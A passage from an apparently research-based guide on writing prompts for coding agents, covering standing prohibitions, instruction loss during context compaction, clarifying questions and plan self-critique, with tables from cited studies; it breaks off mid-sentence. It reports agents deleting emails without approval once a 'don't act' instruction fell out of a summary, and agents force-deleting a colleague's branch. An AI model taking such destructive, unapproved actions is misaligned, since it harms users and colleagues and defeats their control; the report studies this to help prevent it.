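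For the branches, a context file might include the line "delete only branches that the user created". This wouldn't help an agent pass more tests, but it might stop the agent from deleting a colleague's work. Neither study measured oversteps, so their results are good evidence against long repository descriptions but only weak evidence against a short list of prohibitions. The prohibitions have to be in a file that the harness loads automatically. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an evaluation in which agents opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs when nothing reminded them.

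### Clauses that weaken during a session

An agent can become less likely to follow an instruction even while it is still in the context window. McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) covers 1,650 Claude Code sessions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that the odds of compliance in that study fell as the agent wrote more functions in a session, although this finding was exploratory. It also reports that the structure of the configuration file had no detectable effect.

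Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than demands as a conversation grows longer, an effect Gamage tested in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026). By Kutomanov's account, Mistral Large 3 followed 73% of its prohibitions at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but carried out every required action throughout. Gamage's main explanation is that a prohibition near the start competes for the model's attention with all the text that follows. A second possible explanation is that the model can imitate the required actions in its earlier replies but has no such examples for prohibitions. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations. The coding agents tested by Huang and colleagues broke prohibitions slightly less often than demands, so the pattern may depend on the model and on the kind of rule.

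Repeating the rules improves compliance. MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, spreads rules about the form of the model's answers across a conversation. Compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth, but repeating all the rules at the end of the prompt raised it by 22.3 points on average, so part of the difficulty was finding the rules in the conversation.

### Clauses that disappear from the summary

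Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary, can remove a clause altogether. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on user instructions in *Lost in Context Compaction*, prompted by a reported incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue."

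In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary included it. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Repeating the instruction is therefore worthwhile, but it is not enough to protect something irreplaceable.

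In wider tests with 15 such instructions, the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In one set of agent sessions, the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions when the session was 10,000 tokens long, but the rate fell substantially as sessions approached 100,000 tokens. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material.

Frontier models also lose instructions when their earlier context is summarized. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its executable file under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what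 to leave alone about six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

Ordinary test scores can fail to show this loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores barely changed when Salle and colleagues made the harness compact the session earlier and therefore more often. An agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out by rereading its own files, but it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation. After compaction, for example, it can list the branches again and see that test/payments exists, but the list won't include the user's instruction to leave the payments work alone.

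Where a clause is written therefore affects whether it survives. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, the rules were in the user's first message, which the summary replaced, while the harness kept the system prompt unchanged. A prohibition in the system prompt would still have been there after the tenth summary. For rules that users give in conversation, Wang and colleagues added a separate step that collected the user's standing instructions and attached them to each summary. This step kept over 90% of the instructions. When the researchers then gave models a choice between an action that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it, the models obeyed 93.4–96.3% of the time.

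## Clarifying questions before and during the work

A clause kept in every summary still doesn't help if the user never supplied a fact it depends on. For example, "Delete the old test branches" doesn't specify which branches the user means. The agent can look up who wrote each branch and whether it is merged, but not which ones the user wants deleted, so it has to ask or proceed without knowing.

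Clarifying questions also interrupt the user, who must stop, read and reply while the agent waits. An agent that asked about everything would save the user no work, so agents need to judge which questions are worth the interruption and when to ask them.

### What an answer is worth

The decision theorist Ronald Howard set out the standard way to value information in 1966. Information has value only if it leads someone to choose a better action. The value of a question is therefore the expected loss from the best action chosen without the answer, minus the expected loss from the best action chosen with it. A question is worth asking if that value exceeds the loss caused by the interruption.

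Suppose the agent has listed the branches and seen that test/login is merged and test/payments isn't. Because the user wrote "branches", the agent estimates a 60% chance that the user wants both deleted and a 40% chance that the user means only test/login. If it deletes test/payments by mistake, a colleague loses a week's work, or 2,400 minutes. If it leaves test/payments when the user wanted it deleted, the user spends 2 minutes asking again. Asking a clarifying question takes 3 minutes.

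| What the agent does | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Deletes both branches | 0.4 × 2,400 = 960 |
| Deletes test/login and leaves test/payments | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Asks, then does what the user says | 3 |

The value of a question depends on what the agent would do without an answer. On these numbers, a cautious agent shouldn't ask, because asking would take 3 minutes and the answer would save only 1.2. For an agent that would otherwise delete both branches, the same question saves 957 minutes.

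Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, build this dependence into their definition. If h is the interaction so far and z is something the agent could ask about, the value of asking is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where Q is the expected result if the agent asks about z and then carries on, and V is the expected result if it just carries on. Howard's calculation assumes that whoever receives the answer makes the best use of it. Q and V describe the actual agent, which may ignore the answer, misuse it or have managed well enough alone. In one of their examples, an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but couldn't affect the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle it.

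A user writing a prompt doesn't know in advance whether the agent will be cautious. With the costs above, the rule "ask before deleting an unmerged branch" wastes 1.8 minutes if the agent is careful and saves 957 if it isn't, which makes it a good rule. More generally, if a proposed action has probability p of being wrong and would then cost L, and asking costs c, the agent should ask before acting when

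p × L > c.

The agent should ask before deleting an unmerged branch that would take 2,400 minutes to redo, unless it is about 99.9% sure. For a merged branch that anyone can restore in five minutes, it should ask only if it is more than 60% likely to be wrong. These figures are invented, but doubling or halving any of them would not change the advice, because the two cases differ so much. Asking can also cause a much longer delay, for instance if nobody will answer until morning. In that case the agent can still delete test/login and leave test/payments alone.

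### Asking, assuming and guessing

An agent that lacks a fact can ask and wait for the reply, state an assumption and proceed ("I'm taking 'old' to mean merged, so I'll delete test/login only"), or guess silently. If it guesses silently, the user may never learn that there was a choice.

Stating an assumption takes less effort from the user than asking a question, and it still gives them a chance to object if they read it in time or can undo the result. If the agent writes "I assumed you meant both branches" only in its final report, the user learns why test/payments was lost, but too late to prevent it. An agent can also first do the part that every reading of the request has in common, then ask about the rest.

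Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, recorded which option deep research agents chose. These agents search for sources over many steps and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out of their queries, the team collected 176 cases in which a junior researcher added information after seeing the agent's first answer. The additions were mainly limits of scope (such as a period or place), precise technical terms, and preferences about the answer. The team then took queries from three benchmarks, removed the same kinds of information or made it vaguer, and gave the original and altered queries to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

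A judge model scored every report against the complete query. Removing the query's scope or blurring its terms lowered scores significantly for most agents and benchmarks, while removing preferences usually made less difference. For the two agents that gave citations, the share of cited documents that supported the claims didn't change significantly. A report that answers the wrong question can therefore be just as well supported, and a user can't spot the problem by checking the references.

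The system prompt didn't tell these agents that a query might be incomplete, and most often they guessed silently. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, the runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than those in which the agent noticed nothing. This shows that an agent can identify a gap and still fill it badly, but not that stating an assumption does harm. The agents probably noticed the most serious gaps, as Wen and colleagues also suggest, and serious gaps reduce quality more whatever the agent does about them.

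Coding agents differ widely in how often they ask, as the UnderspecBench tests showed.

### Questions that users can answer

A clarifying question can be about the right fact and still fail because the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which facts are worth asking about in bug reports and whether users can supply them. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, with some information left out. An agent running the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 43.8% of a sample of 700 with the full reports, but only 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

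The importance of each kind of information was estimated with Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among several factors by averaging each factor's effect over many combinations of the others. Information about the error, such as the error message, scored 0.183, details of how to implement the fix scored 0.098, and the expected behaviour scored 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative.

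Vijayvargiya and colleagues give inconsistent figures for what was missing from a set of vague reports. In their table, error information is missing from 65% of the reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but the two percentages are swapped in their text. They conclude that the facts people most often omit are not the ones agents need most. If the table is correct, that conclusion is wrong, because error information is both what people most often omit and what agents need most.

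Their second finding doesn't depend on those figures. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable, which they defined as having an answer in the original report but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run, such as the Python version or the full error output. Unanswerable ones more often asked about the program's internals ("What is the middleware execution order?") or for a judgement ("What is the optimal version?"). The individual differences were small, and the original report is only a rough guide to what its author knew.

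When an agent is cleaning up stale branches, a good question is "Do you want test/payments deleted as well? It has commits by a colleague that aren't in the main line." The user can answer that without looking anything up, and the answer determines what the agent does. "What is your retention policy for stale branches?" is a poor question because the user may not have one, and "Is test/login merged?" is poor because the agent can look it up.

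Vague wording may be harder for agents than missing information. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a loose one. Without asking questions, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clear problems it was given and 8.9% of the vague ones. It did worst with loose terms, at 6.7%, compared with 9.8% for missing goals and 10.4% for missing conditions. Reviewers kept only problems that nobody could solve without making assumptions, which partly explains the overall drop. The differences between the three types are modest, but they fit the branch case. An agent may notice that a request names no branch and still overlook that "old" is undefined.

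### How much of the missing information agents recover

*SWE-Clar* measured how much asking questions helps on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from real freelance software projects that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a simulated client who has the full requirements. A supervising model checks each reply before the agent sees it. When the agent decides it knows enough, it must build the software without further help, and passes only if the result satisfies every acceptance test. Two of the nine models also attempted the tasks once without asking questions and once with the complete requirements. The table shows the percentage of tasks these two models passed.

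| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

These gains are very large, but the tests check details, such as input formats, that the agent may have no way to learn except by asking, so guessing is almost hopeless. Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

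Agents fell short mostly because they stopped asking questions too soon. They could ask as many as they wanted, but by the end of a typical conversation the client had fully disclosed only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When agents later had to explain the fully disclosed requirements, they got 2.8–6.4% wrong and gave partial answers on another 2.4–14.9%.

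Answers can also be wrong. The simulated client was given the requirements, but the first drafts of about 300 of its 4,418 replies were wrong, and the supervisor sent them back. Real users have no supervisor to check their answers, and they may remember test/payments as finished when it isn't. When an agent asks about a fact it can check, it should therefore check first and include the result in the question.

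### Gains from prompting and gains from training

The prompt in these tests told the agents to ask about anything missing, and the client always replied. The results therefore combine the effects of the instruction, the opportunity to ask and the answers. They don't show how much a user would gain just by adding "ask me if anything is unclear" to a prompt.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared prompting and training more closely by keeping the coding agent fixed and changing only the model that asked the questions. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, with rewards for questions that were specific, answerable, likely to help and not redundant. On 250 incomplete bug reports, the agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% when given the full report. It solved 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, which was only prompted, and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI.

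CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three bug reports, so training didn't clearly produce better results than prompting a much stronger model. Training did reduce the burden on the user, since CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. On one report where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI made the better choice and asked none.

When the researchers trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. They think this shows that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. That is possible, but the agent still did slightly better than with no questions. The agent also reached 29.6% with help from the small model GPT-5 nano, with almost the same share of answerable questions, so something else must have contributed to the fall.

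Huang and colleagues compared several approaches on one small model, Qwen3-4B. To train it with CLEAT, they took a point in a conversation and ran the agent from there several times with a particular question asked and several times without it. The difference between the average results of the two sets of runs estimates g(h, z). A small controller learned to predict these values, and the agent learned from the outcomes of the same runs. In use, the controller has the agent ask the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero.

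The next table compares this with other methods. The prompting column gives the best of four techniques. The threshold column gives the best of three rules that trigger a question when a score for how uncertain the request is, or how useful a question would be, exceeds a set level. All values are percentages.

| Test | No special method | Best prompting | Best threshold | Best other training | CLEAT |
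|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning travel | 26.7 | 29.3 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Judging whether a request is incomplete | 65.7 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 35.0 |
| Retail service | 20.9 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 20.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Questions with missing information | 38.7 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 |

Prompting raised scores by 1 to 7 points, even with the best technique chosen for each test. CLEAT raised them by 5 to 37 points. Its lead over the next best method is large for travel but too small to mean much for telecom. Threshold rules were inconsistent. One did well on travel but lowered the score on another test from 49.1% to 20.3%.

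The experiments also support the idea that an informative answer is not necessarily a useful one. When the researchers guided training by how much an answer would reveal about the user's goal, instead of by its value for the task, scores were 3.3 points lower on the airline test and 2.0 points lower on the telecom test than with unguided training.

Most people who write prompts can't retrain the model, so only the prompting column applies to them. That column probably understates what they can achieve with a leading model, since a 4-billion-parameter model follows elaborate instructions less well, and GPT-5 with only a prompt came close to CLARITI. All these results come from simulated users.

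### When to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. The researchers turned off the agent's tool for asking questions and supplied the missing fact at a fixed point in its work, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This kept the agent's skill at asking from affecting the results.

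The study used 84 variants of tasks from three benchmarks. Each variant lacked at least one of four kinds of information: the goal (what to deliver), an input (such as where the data is), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. Agents received the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model had needed with a complete instruction. For comparison, they also worked from the complete instruction and from the incomplete one with no later help. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025.

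The researchers expected the value of information (VOI) to fall as the agent committed itself. They express this as a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

VOI(0) is the value of the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact. If four of an agent's first ten actions relied on its guess about the missing fact, the answer can be worth at most 60% of its original value. C(t) should rise faster for a missing goal than for a missing input, because a missing goal affects almost every step, while a missing input affects only the steps that use it.

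The bound is rough because it counts all actions equally and assumes none can be undone. If the agent lists and inspects branches nine times and then deletes test/payments, C(t) is only 0.1, but the answer comes too late to help the colleague. If the agent has spent all ten actions editing the wrong file, C(t) is 1, but it can restore the file and still make full use of the answer.

The table shows pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) on two of the benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tool-calling tasks of 6–20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro has code-repair tasks.

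| Missing fact and benchmark | Complete instruction | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
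| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through the task worked nearly as well as giving the complete instruction at the start, while supplying it at 70% was no better than never supplying it. Supplying a missing input still helped a little up to the midpoint. In tasks this short, 10% means the first or second action, so it is best to settle the goal before starting. The samples are small: the goal results cover 18 pairs of a task and a model, and the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a fall from 14 pairs with a success to 9.

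The results contradict the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that supplying any type of information after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, constraints supplied at 90% gave a pass@3 of 0.68, against 0.56 without them, and late goals, inputs and context also scored higher than no answer. On MCP-Atlas, late goals made practically no difference (0.39 against 0.40). Late inputs did lower the score at 90%, from 0.33 to 0.25, but that is a difference of only about two pairs out of 28.

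Late answers probably helped more on SWE-Bench Pro because an agent can rewrite code. The method may also overstate their benefit. Some of these tasks needed only one action with a complete instruction, so all five "times" fell on the first action. An agent with an incomplete instruction may also work for longer, in which case the point labeled 90% comes less than 90% of the way through its run. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, timing made little visible difference because the agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions.

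Pass@3 doesn't measure consistency, so an early answer could raise the score while the agent still failed two times out of three. The study doesn't report pass^3.

Delaying the answer to a clarifying question also wastes work. The waste was estimated as the share of actions before the answer that matched nothing in a fully informed run. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. Some of the unmatched actions were useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on the waste.

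When agents could choose when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues gave three of the models a tool for asking questions and ran each for 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues present this as natural behaviour, but their prompt said that the task might lack critical information and told the models to use the tool to get it. The rates could well be lower without that instruction. Gemini never asked even with it, so a general instruction to ask may not be enough.

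*SWE-Clar* gives a further reason to ask early. In an extra experiment, agents could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. GPT-5.6 Luna then passed 26% of the tasks, down from 49% when it had to finish asking first, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13%, down from 39%. Both also understood the requirements less well at the end. This may be because the agents started building too soon and then mixed up their old assumptions with the client's later answers. Both still did much better than with no questions at all.

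A ban on later questions would be a mistake in ordinary work, because some facts emerge only as the work goes on. In the real client conversations behind those tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. If the agent discovers halfway through that someone pushed a new commit to test/login that morning, it should stop and ask.

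### Too many questions, and approval without reading

Extra questions bring diminishing returns. In the bug-report study, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and users could answer a smaller share of them. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may explain this gap, although they describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. The models also differ in many other ways that could affect success.

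How an agent groups its questions also affects the burden on the user. ClarEval counted the turns that eleven agents, all instructed to clarify, took to recover missing technical conditions. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the conditions in an average of 1.49 turns, often by putting several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% in an average of 2.40 turns, and tended to ask one question, wait for the reply and only then identify the next gap. The average excludes conditions that the agent never recovered, so an agent that stops asking early can look efficient. Aider with GPT-5 averaged 1.58 turns but recovered only 39.6%.

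Li and colleagues therefore also use a score that gives 1/log₂(n + 1) for a condition the agent recovers in turn n and zero for one it never recovers. A condition recovered in the first turn is worth 1, in the second 0.63 and in the third 0.5. The score still measures turns rather than the user's effort, so a message with eight questions counts as one turn. Three short questions in one message are probably a reasonable compromise.

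The more serious danger is that users stop reading the questions. Many harnesses ask for permission before each command, and a user who has approved nineteen harmless commands is likely to approve the twentieth without looking. This problem is well documented in medicine. In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of its drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but people who get used to dismissing irrelevant alerts learn to dismiss important ones too. The clarification experiments can't detect this effect, because their simulated users read every question.

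In the branch example, careless approval makes asking a much worse option. Suppose the agent asks "Delete test/login and test/payments?" and one time in twenty the user says yes without reading. The expected time lost by asking rises from 3 minutes to 3 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 2,400 = 51 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes for deleting only test/login and reporting that test/payments is still there. An agent that can act cautiously shouldn't rely on a quick "yes" instead.

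The form of the question can make careless approval harder. "Which of these branches should I delete?" has no yes-or-no answer, so the user has to look at the list. The agent should also save its questions for decisions that matter, and a user can put both points in the prompt:

- Look up whatever you can in the repository before you ask me anything. You don't need permission to list or read.
- Before you change anything, send me one message with every question whose answer would affect which branches you delete.
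- Show me the candidates and let me name the ones to delete. Don't propose a list for me to approve.
- If you find something unexpected later, stop before the next delete command and ask again.
- If I don't reply, delete nothing that you can't restore.

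## Having the agent criticise its plan before it starts

Once the user has named test/login, the agent knows which branch to delete but can still plan the deletion badly. It might force the deletion before checking that the branch is merged, or also delete the copy on the shared server. A critique before starting is meant to catch these mistakes. The agent may list branches and read their history during the critique, because neither action changes the repository.

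Writers on "self-correction" and "reflection" often have something else in mind:

- Revising a finished answer: the model writes an answer, criticises it and writes a better one. This works for an essay but comes too late for a deleted branch.
- Reflecting after a failed attempt: the agent works out why it failed and tries again, which assumes that someone can undo the failure.
- Criticism by a second model: another model reads the plan, so the critic isn't judging its own work.
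- Approval by a person: the user reads the plan and decides whether the agent may carry it out.

### The premortem

The human model for this step is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described for business readers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before starting a project, a team assumes that it has already failed and asks what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review.

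Klein gives two reasons why this helps. The exercise makes it safe to voice doubts, which people are reluctant to do while a plan is taking shape. Imagining that an event has already happened also helps people explain it. Klein says 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that this improved people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. In one of his examples, retold in *The premortem*, a team was writing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

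Only the second reason could apply to an agent working alone, because it has no colleagues to offend. The experiments with models and agents described below didn't use Klein's wording, although some used a similar question.

### A critique step for the branches

Suppose the user types only "Delete the old test branches", and the agent plans to run `git branch -D test/login test/payments`, where `-D` forces the deletion. If the user had added "Check your plan before you start", the agent could have satisfied that instruction by writing "The plan deletes the old test branches, as requested" and carrying on.

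A more demanding version ties the questions to each command:

Before you change anything, write down every command you plan to run. Then answer these questions for each one:

1. What must be true for this command to be safe?
2. Is it true? Run a command that only reads, and show me the output.
3. What will the repository look like afterwards? Use that as the starting point when you check the next command.
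4. Suppose a colleague has lost work because of this command. How did it happen?

If you find a fault, change the plan and check it again from the beginning. If an answer depends on what I meant, ask me.

Deleting the `test/payments` branch is safe only if `main` contains all its commits. The agent runs `git rev-list --count main..test/payments` to count the commits missing from `main`, gets a number above 0, and has to change the plan.

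### Four premises and the early evidence

The argument for this step depends on four premises:

1. The faults are visible in the plan before anyone runs it.
2. The model can detect them.
3. The model doesn't reject sound plans too often.
4. The model can repair what it finds.

A critic can make two kinds of error. A missed fault is a faulty plan that it accepts, and a false alarm is a sound plan that it rejects. (Papers on planning often call a missed fault a "false positive", because the critic has wrongly declared the plan valid.)

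The first results were encouraging. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, give itself feedback and revise it, with no further training. Across seven tasks, from writing dialogue to mathematical reasoning, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. *Reflexion* (2023) applied a related idea to agents, which wrote down what had gone wrong in a failed attempt and kept the note for the next one.

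Later that year, two papers reported that models were bad at correcting their own answers without outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) compared self-correction with and without labels showing whether an answer was right. Without the labels, GPT-4 and Llama 2 became less accurate on school arithmetic and common-sense questions after reviewing their answers.

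The other paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. Across 100 final plans, the critic rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a plan was valid.

Critics can also reject correct plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tests a critic on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. The critic accepted only 2 of 397 faulty plans, but rejected 100 of 103 correct ones. Self-critique reduced the share of problems solved from 4% to 0%. In ordinary Blocksworld, it raised the share from 40% to 55%, compared with 87% when a program checked the plans instead.

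Models seemed to be better at fixing flawed plans than at finding the flaws. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), after a checking program told GPT-4 what was wrong with plans that had failed, GPT-4 produced correct plans for 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves from their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

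### Checking each action against the state

Planning puzzles turned out to be such a task once the critique prompt was specific enough. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used puzzles with formal rules. To pick up a block in Blocksworld, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Their method is a loop:

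1. The model receives the problem, along with any plans it has already rejected and its criticisms of them. It writes a plan.
2. In a separate call, the same model receives the rules, the problem and the plan. For each action in turn, it looks up the preconditions, checks whether they hold in the current state, and writes out the state that the action produces.
3. The model concludes that the plan is correct, is wrong or doesn't reach the goal. If it judges the plan correct, the loop ends. Otherwise the plan and the critique go into the prompt for the next round.

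The loop allowed up to ten rounds of revision. A checking program scored the final plan but gave the model no feedback. The last column of the table shows the results when that program did supply the feedback. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the values are percentages of problems solved.

| Task | No critique | Self-critique | Program's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
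| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Deliveries | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Deliveries, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Robot in rooms with keys | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Robot in rooms with keys, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

The baseline was already strong because the planning prompts for most of these tasks included 16 solved examples. When five independent critiques voted on each plan, the score on the smaller Blocksworld problems rose further, to 89.3%. On the same problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

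These models were newer than those in the early studies, which may explain part of the difference. But Bohnet and colleagues also removed parts of the critique prompt while keeping the model the same, on 1,000 Blocksworld problems:

| Critique prompt | Solved by first plan (%) | Solved after critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle and three steps for each action | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Three steps for each action, without the rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
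| "Verify each action", without the steps or rules | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| "Verify the plan" | 56.1 | 57.5 |

The most useful result for anyone writing a critique step is the gap between a general request to verify the plan, which gained 1.4 percentage points, and the full prompt, which gained 23.8. The general request also led to fewer rounds of critique, averaging 1.7 per problem against about 3 with the full prompt (3.4 and 6.1 model calls, at two calls per round). Most of the errors that remained with the full prompt were missed faults, and false alarms were rare.

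A puzzle prompt contains all the rules and the complete starting state, but an agent deleting branches has to discover the state for itself, and Git has no rule against destroying a colleague's work.

### Faults that cause no error message

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides good evidence that many faults are visible in a plan, at least for cooking tasks. Six models wrote plans for 100 tasks, and a program simulated each plan step by step to find two kinds of failure. An immediate failure stops an action, such as picking up an egg with full hands. In a latent failure, every action runs but the result is spoiled, as when salad is chopped on a board that has just held raw chicken. Deleting test/payments with a forced command is also a latent failure, because Git reports success.

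Depending on the model, 83–100% of plans contained at least one failure, and 29–56% contained a latent one. The program found the failures using only the plan and a description of the kitchen, so a careful critic with the same knowledge could have found them too.

Feedback during the work is a poor substitute for this kind of critique. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the result of each step, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The agent got no feedback about the contamination, and its extra actions created more chances for it to occur.

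Lu and colleagues then tested two kinds of critique. In the single review, the model checked the complete plan once against a list of common faults. In the step-by-step check, it predicted the effect of each action as it wrote the plan, looked for hazards or violated preconditions, and changed the action if it found any. The table gives the average number of failures per plan without critique, with the single review and with the step-by-step check.

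| Model | Immediate: none / review / step by step | Latent: none / review / step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.75 / 1.22 / 0.47 | 1.11 / 0.40 / 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.64 / 1.90 / 0.54 | 1.06 / 0.26 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.97 / 2.27 / 1.08 | 0.50 / 0.74 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.88 / 5.50 / 1.66 | 1.66 / 1.60 / 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4.42 / 4.37 / 4.12 | 1.73 / 1.35 / 1.32 |
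| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.44 / 5.72 / 4.38 | 1.09 / 1.04 / 0.92 |

Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama had more total failures after the single review than before it. Lu and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step check works much better, but for the two strongest models this holds only for immediate failures. The two methods did about equally well on latent failures, which matter more for irreversible work.

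The results also depended on what the critic looked for. Latent failures fell from 1.11 per plan without critique to 0.55 when GPT-5.4 only looked for hazards, but they did not fall when it only tracked the state and checked preconditions (1.13). Questions about preconditions are therefore not enough by themselves. The branch critique also needs the question about a colleague's lost work, to catch harm that Git's own conditions allow.

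### Blind spots for one's own errors

A model may miss a fault because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't question its own words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The blind spot is

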